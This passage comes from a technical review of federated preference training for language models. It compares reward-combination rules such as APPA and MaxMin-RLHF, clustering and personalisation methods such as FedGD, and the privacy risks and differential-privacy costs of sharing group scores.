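4. Otherwise, it gives each answer the score log[(1/N) Σ_g exp(α_g · r_g)].
5. It updates the histories: the new h_g is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the group's average reward on the batch.

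Suppose three groups have histories of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Subtracting each from 1 and dividing by 0.1 gives exponents of 2, 3 and 5, which produce weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

| Rewards from the three groups | Average | Minimum | APPA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.164 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.346 |

APPA scores the even answer above the one with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, much as the minimum rule would, even though the even answer has a lower average. But the answer with the highest APPA score gives one group only 0.2, which the minimum rule would reject. It scores highest because that group has done well so far and the group with the poor history now gets 0.9. Letting groups take turns in this way is closer to the aim of MaxMin-RLHF than taking the minimum for each answer.

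The logarithm and the exponentials have little effect on APPA's score. The weights add up to 1 and the rewards are at most 1, so the exponents are small, and the score is roughly the weighted average Σ α_g · r_g divided by the number of groups. The weighted averages for the three answers in the table are 0.47, 0.60 and 0.86, which rank the answers in the same order as APPA's scores. In effect, APPA is a weighted average that gives more weight to lagging groups. In this example, it favours them about as strongly as q-fair learning with q between 3 and 4.

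The guarantees of Park and colleagues do not carry over to this formula, which deliberately breaks symmetry by giving groups with different histories different weights. Its exponents are all positive, which tilts the result towards the highest rewards. When the groups' histories are equal, it therefore gives slightly higher scores to unequal rewards. For example, with three groups weighted 1/3 each, rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 score 0.236, while three rewards of 0.7 score 0.233. Srewa and colleagues describe their formula as a modification of the family, not a member of it. They also acknowledge that a group with a larger α_g usually has more influence on the update, but not on every answer.

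### The evaluation of December 2025

Srewa and colleagues first tested an earlier version of the adaptive rule on Gemma-2-2B, with all the countries in GlobalOpinionQA as clients. That version switched to plain averaging at a Fairness Index of 0.9 instead of 0.99. They trained the policy with six rewards and compared the adaptive rule with the average, minimum and maximum.

That threshold may have kept the adaptive formula from having any effect in some of the tests. On opinion shares, the index was already 0.98 by the Wasserstein measure and 0.97 by the cosine measure before reinforcement learning began, so with either as the reward, the server would have used the plain average almost from the start. The results with the cosine reward fit this explanation, since the adaptive and average rules produced the same figures in most columns, including an average Wasserstein distance of 0.05 and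 a worst-group distance of 0.06.

The runs with Wasserstein and KL rewards have a more serious problem. The December paper defines both rewards as plain distances, so the best-served group has the smallest value. Unless the code reversed the scores before combining them, the rule labelled "minimum" used the score of the best-served group, and the adaptive weights favoured groups that were already well served. The paper describes no such reversal, so the labels in those runs may be misleading.

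The rankings avoid both problems, since a higher Borda reward is better and the index started at 0.87. These are the results when Borda was also the training reward:

| Rule | Fairness Index | Average score | Worst-group score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
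| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and the best index, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-off country. The paper's discussion gives the adaptive rule's worst-group score as about 0.61, but in the results table that figure is its average score.

The maximum rule rewards an answer for pleasing just one country, yet the worst-off country did as well under it as under the adaptive rule. Countries' answers to these questions must overlap a good deal, so that learning to predict one country's ranking helps with the others, and the choice of rule can't matter very much on data like these. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be relatively easy to align across groups and call for tests with sharper conflicts.

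### The evaluation of April 2026

The second evaluation covers three models, two tasks and two collections of survey questions. Each table cell gives the average alignment score, then the worst-group score. Both scores use the same reward as training.

| Task and groups | Model | Plain average | Minimum | APPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion shares, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
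| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Opinion shares, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| Rankings, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
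| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Rankings, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The table leaves out one combination, Qwen3-0.6B on the opinion shares of US groups, where the minimum rule did best, averaging 0.823 against 0.780 for APPA. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size.

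APPA comes first in most of the other cells, and the headline claim is that it improves worst-group alignment "by up to 28%" over averaging. That figure comes from a single case, the country rankings with Gemma-2-2B, where the worst-group score was 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. The untrained model scored 0.434, so APPA's gain over it is 6%. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered the score to 0.329 before reinforcement learning started. On opinion shares, the typical gain over averaging for countries is about 0.03, from roughly 0.81 to 0.84. Qwen3-0.6B gained 0.10, but mainly because its run with plain averaging had made no progress.

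None of the rules substantially improved the worst-off US group's ranking score. A random ranking of four options earns 0.25 on average, and one of five options earns 0.20, so worst-group scores between 0.21 and 0.32 are not far above guessing. After fine-tuning alone, the worst-group score was 0.318 with Gemma-2-2B and 0.239 with Qwen3-0.6B, slightly higher than after training with any of the three rules.

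Neither paper reports repeated runs or error bars. Results from reinforcement learning on small models vary from run to run, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between single runs is weak evidence.

There is also reason to doubt that the weights caused the gains on the country data. A difference of 0.1 in history multiplies a group's weight by 2.7. After fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B's worst country was only 0.007 below the average, which gives it just 7% more weight than a typical country, so APPA must have started out almost identical to plain averaging. If the weights were responsible, the gain should be larger where they differ more. Among US groups the gap was 0.121, enough to multiply the worst group's weight by 3.4, yet the worst-group score improved less (0.019, compared with 0.031 for countries).

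### What the Fairness Index misses

The Fairness Index measures only how similar the groups' scores are. If three groups each get 0.3, the index is 1. If they get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.9897, just below APPA's threshold. The server would therefore use plain averaging in the first case and apply a correction in the second, although every group is far better off in the second. Lowering the scores of the best-served groups also raises the index without helping anybody. APPA doesn't reward this directly, since its formula rises whenever any group's reward rises, but a reader who ranks methods by the index would favour a method that lowered those scores.

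The index also changes with the scale of the reward. If two groups' cosine similarities to the policy's answer are 0.8 and 0.4, the index is 0.90. After the conversion ½(1 + cosine), which Srewa and colleagues adopted in April, the rewards become 0.9 and 0.7 and the index rises to 0.985. Comparing index values between different rewards, or between the two evaluations, is therefore unsafe.

In the April results on country opinion shares, the index separates the rules much more clearly than the alignment scores do. It is about 0.97 with plain averaging and above 0.999 with the minimum rule or APPA, which corresponds to a typical spread between countries of about 18% of the mean under averaging and 2% under the other two. For Gemma-2-2B, the index under averaging is exactly 0.0300 below the index under the minimum rule on all three measures, and for Llama-3.2-3B the differences are 0.0300, 0.0300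 and 0.0301. Separate training runs would not normally differ by such consistent amounts. APPA switches to plain averaging once the index reaches 0.99, so it is also hard to see why the index went on to 0.9994 when averaging from the start left it at 0.9695. The paper does not discuss either point, and until someone reproduces the runs, the worst-group score is the better guide.

A full comparison would also measure how well a separate policy could serve each group. A group may score low because its preferences had too little influence on the shared policy, or because its opinions are hard for any model to predict. The minimum rule and APPA give the group extra weight in either case, but in the second case this lowers other groups' rewards and achieves little.

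### When the worst-off group has little data

Worst-group rules require an estimate of how badly off each group is, and small groups supply the least data for it. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues with minorities of different sizes. In that experiment, the majority likes positive reviews and the minority likes short ones. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority fared clearly worse as its share fell, and the two groups came close to parity only when that share reached about 20%.

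Because each group has a separate reward model, the statistical bound on that model's error depends on how many comparisons the group provides. The bound shrinks with the square root of that number, so a group with a hundredth as many comparisons as another has a bound about ten times as large. When the server tries to protect a minority group, it may therefore rely on a reward model that is wrong about what the minority wants.

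Mukherjee and colleagues split each group's reward into a shared and a private part:

r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B · w_u⟩

Here φ(x, y) is the list of d numbers with which the language model represents a question and answer. The matrix B, which all groups train together, has d rows and K columns, one for each trait, such as brevity or cheerfulness. The weights w_u, which are non-negative and add up to 1, measure how much group u cares about each trait. If d is 768 and K is 4, a small group only has to determine four weights once B is known, instead of 768 parameters. Because the weights can't be negative, two groups with opposite tastes need two traits, such as one for short answers and one for long ones.

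The method still maximises the reward of the worst-off group. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it beat MaxMin-RLHF most clearly when the minority was small. Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain in win rate of up to 20% in the version published at AAAI in March 2026.

They also prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferred distribution over answers has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most spread out. This group distinguishes least between answers, so a worst-group rule could give most of the weight to people who hardly mind which answer they get. Identifying the worst-off group can also require a lot more data. The extra data required grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest gap between the groups' entropies, so halving the gap multiplies the requirement by 16.

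The system behind APPA shares information between groups through a common predictor, so small groups may be less of a problem for it than for MaxMin-RLHF. Nobody has compared the two on this point.

### Asking one client at a time

The rules so far combine the same groups' rewards for every answer, whatever the question. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* introduces Mixture-of-Rewards, in which a small network, the router, selects which client's reward to use. Each client trains its own reward model and standardises its scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The clients train the router with FedAvg to predict which client an example came from. During reinforcement learning, the router takes each question and answer and sends them to the client that seems most relevant, and only that client returns a score. The server keeps adjusting the router based on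 how the policy's training progresses.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a multiple-choice benchmark about images. Of the three clients, one specialised in diagrams, one in books, maps and posters, and one in the position of objects.

| Method | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Model before this training | 62.4% |
| Mixture-of-Rewards | 70.1% |
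| Mixture-of-Rewards without standardised scores | 54.2% |
| One reward model trained with FedAvg | 62.7% |
| Average of the clients' rewards | 61.1% |
| Random choice of client | 50.0% |
| Adaptive rule of December 2025 | 48.2% |

Leaving out the standardisation lowered the result by 16 points, more than training had raised it. This happened because the scale of reward models is arbitrary, which may also explain the poor result of the adaptive rule, whose weights assume rewards between 0 and 1. If one client's raw scores are on average 1 lower than another's, the reversed softmax gives the lower-scoring client e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight. The adaptive rule did much better in other tests, and it slightly outperformed the router when the training questions came from a different distribution than any client's data.

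The benchmark has correct answers, so it makes sense to send a question about a diagram to the client with expertise in diagrams. With demographic groups, the router would determine whose opinion counts. If older people's records were mostly about pensions, a question about pensions would go to their client alone, and younger people, who will pay for those pensions, would have no influence on the answer. With survey data, the router might not even learn to match questions to groups, because many countries answered the same questions with the same options, and the question and answer often don't show which country they came from.

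## One shared model, one per cluster or one per client

Every rule for combining rewards produces a single policy, so two groups that want opposite answers must compromise or take turns. The alternative is to give them different models. With clustering, the server keeps several models, and each client trains and uses the one that fits its data best. With personalisation, all clients first train one shared model, and each then continues training it on its own data. Both ideas are older than federated preference training, and researchers first tested them on tasks where clients hardly disagree about the right answer.

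### Two early methods

Clustering is hard when nobody knows which clients belong together. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, proposed the iterative federated clustering algorithm (IFCA), in which the clients sort themselves. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends all the cluster models to the participating clients.
2. Each client calculates every model's loss on its own data and picks the model with the lowest.
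3. The client trains that model and returns it with the number of its cluster.
4. The server averages the returned models within each cluster.

FedBiscuit groups its clients in much the same way but forces the clusters to be equally large.

Ghosh and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and gave each client only one rotation. With 1,200 clients holding 200 images each, IFCA reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for one shared model and 80.1% for models that each client trained alone. Their proof for linear models requires each model to start fairly close to its cluster's optimum. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) therefore groups clients by similarity before training. Clustering also adds computation, since with four clusters each client evaluates four models and the server computes four averages,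 as *PQFed* (2025) points out.

Rotated digits are an easier problem than conflicting preferences. The rotation is visible in the image, except in cases such as an upside-down 6, so one large enough network could learn to read digits at all four rotations.

Ditto is an early personalisation method. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have each client k keep a private model vₖ alongside the shared model w and minimise

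Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2) · ‖vₖ − w‖²

With λ = 0, each client trains alone, and with a very large λ, every client uses the shared model. The penalty resembles the one in FedProx, but a FedProx client sends its penalised model to the server for averaging, while a Ditto client keeps vₖ local. In the earlier two-client example, where the shared optimum is 0.833, λ = 1 puts client 1's private model at 0.417 and client 2's at 0.972. Client 1's loss falls from 0.347 to 0.087 and client 2's from 0.069 to 0.002, so neither client's gain harms the other.

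For a simple estimation problem with honest clients, Li and colleagues derive the best setting as λ = σ²/(nτ²), where σ² is the noise in one observation, n is the number of observations per client, and τ² measures how much the clients truly differ. If σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the best λ is 1 for a client with 10 observations and 0.01 for one with 1,000. A demographic group with thousands of records would therefore gain little from the other groups' data.

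On handwritten characters from different writers, Ditto, which trains a personalised model for each client, averaged 83.4% accuracy across clients, with a standard deviation of 9 points. A method that trains a single model and gives more weight to clients with high losses averaged 80.9%, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

### A shared model that is right half the time

Ghosh and colleagues doubted that fine-tuning one shared model would work for clients from very different clusters. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues tested this with the same 40 simulated clients as before, in four groups of ten that disagree about reading level and humour. The reward models were LoRA versions of Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. In each of 200 rounds, five clients trained for 30 steps. Each client then used its own choices to fine-tune the model it received.

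| Training before personalisation | Accuracy at the start | After 10 local steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model on everyone's pooled data | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| One model per true group, each on its group's pooled data | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| One shared model, FedAvg | 50.4% | 93.5% |

The FedAvg model starts no better than guessing, but after ten steps it beats models trained only on data from the client's own group. Ten steps use at most 160 of a client's 1,200 training choices. The shared training is essential, because clients that trained entirely alone reached only 58.1% after 80 steps.

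FedAvg's two-point lead over the group models is less certain than the jump from 50% to 93%, since each client has only 50 test choices. In a longer run of 400 rounds, the two methods were almost level after ten local steps (92.5% for FedAvg and 92.2% for the group models), but FedAvg was three points ahead after 80 local steps.

Chapter 4 of the dissertation by Kim, the paper's first author, also compares the single shared model with separate federated models for each true group. Each group's model was trained for a quarter of the rounds to keep the total work equal. The group models were better before fine-tuning, but the shared model was better after a little fine-tuning. The shared model also led to better personal models than two clustering methods that had to infer the groups.

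### Why averaging keeps what the clients share

Clients with opposite tastes can still train something useful together, as a small example shows. Let the reward difference between a humorous and a serious answer be u · v, where v measures how strongly the network responds to humour and u determines whether that response raises or lowers the reward. One group always chooses the humorous answer, and another of the same size always chooses the serious one. Training starts at u = 0 and v = 1, with a step size of 0.5.

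| Local steps per round | First group's u | Second group's u | Both groups' v | After averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 | u = 0, v = 1.00 |
| 2 | +0.47 | −0.47 | 1.05 | u = 0, v = 1.05 |
| 5 | +1.01 | −1.01 | 1.36 | u = 0, v = 1.36 |

Once u moves away from zero in either direction, a larger v lowers the loss for both groups. Averaging cancels the opposite values of u and keeps the increase in v. With pooled data, the groups' gradients cancel at every step, so neither u nor v changes. FedAvg with one local step per round has the same problem.

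The experiments by Kim and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. FedAvg's advantage over pooled training grew as they raised the number of local steps from 1 to 30 and mostly disappeared when they made the learning rate ten times smaller. So client drift, which normally harms a shared model, helps make this one a good starting point. In the example, an ideal drift correction would keep both groups at u = 0, and v would never grow.

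After training, the FedAvg model gave the two answers in a pair similar rewards. Its average margin, the reward of the client's preferred answer minus that of the other, was +2.4 on test choices it got right and −2.3 on those it got wrong. The pooled model's margins were about +16 and −16, which means it was nearly certain either way. Memorisation is a likely reason. Each of the 26,000 pairs per trait seems to have gone to only one client (40 × 650 = 26,000), so the pooled model could memorise individual choices without learning a rule that applied to new ones.

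Kim and colleagues measure how well a starting point suits fine-tuning with the gradient quotient:

GQ = (1/n) · Σⱼ | gⱼ(θ − ηg(θ)) / gⱼ(θ) − 1 |

Here g is the gradient of a client's loss, θ are the n trainable parameters, and η is the step size. The formula compares each component of the gradient before and after one step. If the gradient doesn't change, GQ is 0 and the next step continues in the same direction. For a simple quadratic loss, GQ is the step size times the curvature, so in the two-client example it is 0.1 for client 1 and 0.5 for client 2. The reward models had an average GQ of 0.10 with FedAvg, 0.86 with one model per true group and 1.14 with pooled data.

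The low value for FedAvg shows that its loss is flat in the directions that matter for fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the small margins, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss −log σ(m) curves most sharply where the margin m is zero. Small margins do make wrong choices easier to correct, since a margin of −2.3 needs a much smaller correction than one of −16. Ten steps corrected 92% of the FedAvg model's wrong choices but only 21% of the pooled model's.

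### When one side is larger

Kim and colleagues split 40 clients into groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, with 30 clients preferring elementary answers. FedAvg reached 61.8% accuracy after 200 rounds, and ten local steps did not improve on that.

The opposite preferences no longer cancelled. In the example with u and v, if three quarters of the clients like humour, five local steps leave the average u at +0.51, and the next round starts from there. In the experiment, the average margin on wrong choices reached −27. One local step moved the margin in the right direction for 97% of these choices, but ten steps corrected only 2%. Clients in the minority thus received a model that could learn their preferences, but only with far more training.

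Changing which clients took part fixed most of this. When the server drew one client from each group and a fifth client at random, accuracy started at 55.0% and rose to 92.4% after ten local steps.

This requires knowing the groups. FedGD, short for federated learning with group debiasing, looks for them first:

1. The server sets up a few trial models, four by default, and assigns each client to one at random.
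2. Clients train the trial model they are assigned to. Every 20 rounds, each client tests all the trial models on choices it has set aside and switches to the one with the lowest loss. The server then resets the trial models to a common reference model, so that they keep nothing from former members.
3. Halfway through training, the server fixes the groups and discards the trial models.
4. In the remaining rounds, the server trains one new shared model. It draws clients evenly from the groups and gives every group present in a round the same weight.
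5. Each client fine-tunes the result on its own choices.

With four trial models, FedGD recovered the true groups exactly. The next table compares methods with a total budget of 400 rounds, of which FedGD uses 200 to find the groups.

| Method, groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 | Accuracy at the start | After 10 local steps | After 80 local steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedGD | 55.0% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
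| FedAvg | 55.6% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| One model per true group | 92.3% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| FedBiscuit's clusters | 78.5% | 77.9% | 80.8% |

FedAvg recovered with more rounds, and after 80 local steps it was as good as FedGD. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows training without preventing it. The shared model's bias may instead depend on which five clients happened to take part in the last few rounds, and a single run cannot rule this out. Either way, FedGD adapts faster but does not produce a better final model.

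The results from the 34 real annotators are weaker evidence. With Qwen2-0.5B and 240 local steps, FedGD reached 64.4%, FedAvg 63.0% and the pooled model 61.0%, while FedBiscuit fell from 59.1% to 57.1%. FedGD's lead over FedAvg was 24 of 1,700 test choices in a single run. It also led by 1.8 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.9 points with Gemma-2B, so the advantage is consistent but small. The annotators largely agreed with one another, so no form of personalisation could gain much.

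FedGD would still need to search for groups if the clients were demographic, because it looks for clients with similar preferences. If 30 of 40 countries prefer elementary answers, giving every country equal weight still produces a biased starting point. FedGD would balance the 30 against the other 10. This makes sense for a model that every country will fine-tune, but it would be a poor way to produce a finished model, since the balanced model is right only 55% of the time.

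### Two results that seem to conflict

Kim's dissertation reports that a single FedAvg model remains the best starting point when the groups differ in size, but in the later paper it fails to adapt in ten steps. Both experiments ran for 200 rounds with five clients in each. The results probably differ because of which groups were large.

| Experiment | Elementary, humorous | Elementary, serious | PhD-level, humorous | PhD-level, serious | Elementary to PhD-level | Humorous to serious |
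| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 20 to 20 | 20 to 20 |
| Kim and colleagues | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 30 to 10 | 20 to 20 |

In the dissertation, the groups are unequal but each trait divides the clients evenly, so opposite preferences can cancel. In the paper, elementary answers have a three-to-one majority. Neither work mentions this difference, but another result in the paper supports it. With only two trial models, FedGD separated the clients by reading level alone, so each group contained both kinds of humour. Balancing those two groups was enough to reach 91.0% after ten steps.

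The sizes of the groups matter less than whether each preference has a majority. Real countries or age bands will rarely split evenly on every trait, so the paper's experiment is the better guide to what to expect from plain FedAvg.

### One model that infers each client's type

Fine-tuning gives every client its own parameters. Koo and colleagues, in a method from May 2026 called FedVPA-GP, keep one set of parameters and describe each client with a latent preference vector z, a list of 32 numbers that the system infers from the client's choices. An encoder receives the difference between the language model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers and outputs a mean and a variance for z. A selector then uses z when it predicts which of two answers the client would choose. The loss has three parts:

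−log P(choice | z) + β · KL(q ‖ p) + λ · L

Here q is the client's distribution over z, and p is the prior, the distribution assumed before looking at the client's data. The KL term stops z from fitting noise. But when a client has few choices, this term can dominate, and z then carries no information about anyone, a failure known as posterior collapse.

Koo and colleagues counter it in two ways. They build each client's prior p from the other clients' distributions, and the client learns which of them to weight most. The server also sorts the clients into preference types, and the term L pulls each client's z towards the reference point for its type while keeping the reference points apart. After this training, the selector labels answers, and the server uses them to train a language model with DPO. The language model takes z as an input.

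The next table gives win rates for Qwen-2 0.5B in the same test as before, with clients split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each cell gives the helpfulness score first.

| Method | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedBiscuit | 48.9% / 75.1% | 44.2% / 71.5% | 42.3% / 69.4% |
| Preference vector without the two additions | 62.2% / 84.6% | 54.2% / 78.1% | 53.1% / 77.3% |
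| FedVPA-GP | 66.5% / 89.2% | 58.3% / 84.1% | 55.2% / 82.3% |

Most of the gain over FedBiscuit comes from the preference vector itself. The additions matter more for clients that took no part in training, for which the system inferred z without changing any parameters. On these clients, FedVPA-GP reached 63.2% on helpfulness and 91.2% on harmlessness, compared with 49.3% and 75.2% without the additions. When only 20% of the clients held helpfulness data, FedVPA-GP's helpfulness score fell by less than two points.

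The method adds only 256 bytes to each client's message and about 18% to the time per round compared with FedDPO. But Koo and colleagues set the number of types to two, matching the two kinds of data they had distributed. With real groups, researchers would not know the number of types in advance, and many groups would be mixtures.

The published formula is also hard to reconcile with the results. It adds an adjustment f(z) to the selector's scores for "A" and "B", and this adjustment does not depend on the answers' content. For a fixed z, it can only make a client more likely to choose the first answer or more likely to choose the second. It cannot make one client prefer the helpful answer and another the harmless one regardless of their order. Either the code does something the formula omits or something else caused the improvement, so the win rates need independent replication.

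### Choosing between one model and many

Separate models remove the compromise between groups, which no worst-group rule can do, but they leave the compromise within each group. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group would answer yes to some question. Any single answer satisfies half the people, while a separate model for each group satisfies 60%. The other 40% of each group still get an answer they disagree with, now because most of their demographic group prefers it.

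Most of the evidence for personal models also does not cover the language model itself. Kim and colleagues trained reward models and tested how well they predict choices. Giving 40 clients their own language models would require running reinforcement learning 40 times or training a policy that takes the client as an input. Jiang and Sarkar avoided this by directly training a private adapter in the language model for each client, but they found no clear gain in accuracy.

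Storage is a smaller problem, because a server can keep one base model and load a LoRA adapter of a few megabytes for each group. But choosing the adapter requires information about the user's group, so users would have to state their religion or politics, or let the system infer them. A conservative Catholic woman from Texas belongs to several groups at once, and these methods don't determine which model she should get.

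Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create "filter bubbles", in which a model reinforces its users' harmful biases. With groups as clients, a Greek model might tell Greeks that Germany has too much influence in the European Union, while a Swedish model tells Swedes that Germany's influence is about right. Neither group would learn how common the other view is. A group whose raters prefer a false answer to a factual question would also get a model that gives that answer. Developers could reduce both risks by personalising only style, such as humour and reading level, the two traits that Kim and colleagues simulated.

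Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A city notice written by a chatbot needs one text for all residents, and a rule against helping with weapons doesn't work if it applies to only some groups' models. People who don't say which group they belong to also need a default model. In these cases, the developer still has to choose a rule for combining the groups' rewards.

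## What the server can learn, and how a group can misreport

Using groups as clients makes two unreliable assumptions: that data are safe while they stay with the group, and that groups report honestly. Scores can reveal a group's opinions almost exactly, and most rules for combining rewards give groups a reason to lie.

### What a score gives away

A group may want to keep three things from the server: how each member answered, what share of the group chose each option, and whether a particular person belongs to the group. Keeping the records local usually hides individual answers, but it does little to hide the shares.

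On a question with two options, the Wasserstein reward is 1 − |p − q|, where p is the share the policy assigns to option 1 and q is the share of the group that chose it. If the server sends out the answer "1.00, 0.00", p is 1 and the reward is q. If 37% of a group chose option 1, its client returns 0.37 and can't tell whether the policy wrote the answer or the server made it up.

A server that follows the protocol can learn the same thing from ordinary training. If the policy answers "0.70, 0.30" and the score is 0.90, q must be 0.60 or 0.80. The score for any different answer shows which one is correct.

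The server needs a few more scores to work out a group's shares when a question has more options. Suppose it puts the whole share on each of four options in turn and receives scores of 0.567, 0.767, 0.700 and 0.433. These correspond to Wasserstein distances of 1.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.7. If Wⱼ is the distance for option j, the share of the group that chose one of the first j options is (1 + Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ)/2. This gives running totals of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for the first three options, so the group's shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

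The server never sees the groups' raw records, so Srewa and colleagues describe their system as privacy-preserving. Their clients score answers against predicted shares, so the server would recover the prediction rather than the survey result. But a prediction accurate enough to train on also shows roughly what the group thinks.

None of this matters for published national surveys, because pollsters release the shares on purpose. It matters when a group is small. Suppose 7 of a client's 20 members said yes to some question, so the share is 35%. If one person leaves and the share falls to 31.6% (6 of 19), anyone who knows who left can tell that this person said yes. When a group is unanimous, the share reveals every member's answer, whatever the group's size.

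Revealing a group's answers on a sensitive topic can harm its members even when the group is large. If a company learns that most members of a local religious minority support a strike, it may treat all of them with suspicion without knowing how any one of them answered. Group membership can also leak even if no scores are revealed. If phones send their answers to be added to a total for Protestants, anyone who sees where the messages go knows which owners are listed as Protestant.

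Under plain averaging, the server needs only the sum of the groups' scores, so secure aggregation could hide each group's scores from it. APPA could not use secure aggregation for these scores because the server needs each group's individual scores to update the weights.

### What updates give away

Model updates can also reveal information about the training data, though they look less revealing than scores. Security researchers have reconstructed images and short texts from clients' gradients and determined whether a particular record was in the training data. Reconstruction is easiest when an update comes from only a few examples and a few local steps, so a national client with thousands of records is less exposed to it than a phone.

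Choices between answers are especially exposed if the server knows the text. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* shows that reversing a choice changes the DPO gradient only along one direction, which is determined by the question and the two answers. If an update came from a single pair and the server knew both answers, the server could calculate this direction and infer the choice from the sign of the update along it. Combining many pairs in one update makes individual choices harder to infer.

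Fan and colleagues acknowledge that FedRLHF would need an addition such as differential privacy to give a formal privacy guarantee. Secure aggregation is another option, but Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) say in *Vision Paper* that researchers have not yet built it into preference training.

### What noise costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a client releases. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

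Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one record can make any output at most about 11% more likely.

Who is protected depends on what counts as a record. To protect a person, D and D′ must differ in everything that one member contributed, while protecting a whole group requires them to differ in everything that one client holds.

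In a group of n people, one person can change the share of yes answers to a question by at most 1/n, so a large group needs little noise. The next table shows the standard deviation of the noise in percentage points for ε = 1. The last column assumes that each member answered 200 yes-or-no questions and the client adds Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001.

| Members surveyed | Sampling error of a 50% share | Noise for one question | Noise for each of 200 questions |
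| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 137 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.69 |

For a group of 10,000 people, the privacy noise on 200 questions is about as large as the sampling error, but for a group of 50 it makes the data unusable. Small groups are most at risk from a leak, and protecting them also reduces accuracy the most.

Privacy losses add up when a client releases several results from the same data, but further processing of a protected result adds no further loss. A client should therefore add noise to its shares once and calculate every score from the noisy shares. If it added fresh noise to each score, the server could average much of it away.

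Protecting a whole group requires noise with a standard deviation of 141 points, however many members the group has, because its data could move its share from 0 to 1. Averaging over a million phones reduces the noise to 0.14 points, but averaging over eight groups only reduces it to 50. This protection also defeats the purpose of the design, since the server is supposed to learn what each group wants.

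For DPO, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* treats the text as public and protects only the choice between responses. The method randomly rescales each pair's loss while keeping the average gradient correct, so it doesn't need to add noise across billions of parameters. It outperformed other private methods on centrally trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. However, it protects each comparison separately, so a person who supplied 200 comparisons has weaker protection than someone who supplied one.

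Jiang and colleagues expect noise to harm DPO more than ordinary fine-tuning, because the DPO gradient is a difference between two gradients and its signal is weak early in training. They conjecture that the number of pairs each client needs is proportional to d/(ε²Δ²), where d is the number of LoRA parameters and Δ is the smallest preference margin in the client's data. If so, halving ε would quadruple the data needed. But when training starts, the policy equals its reference copy and every margin is zero, so the formula would require infinite data. Their experiment used 120 preference pairs and a model with 16 million parameters. Win rates did not improve steadily as the noise decreased, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much noise harms DPO.

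### What European law protects

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin as special categories. It forbids organisations to process such data about identifiable people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Three of the traits that define the US clients in *APPA* (party or ideology, religion and race) fall under this article, but sex, income, education and region do not.

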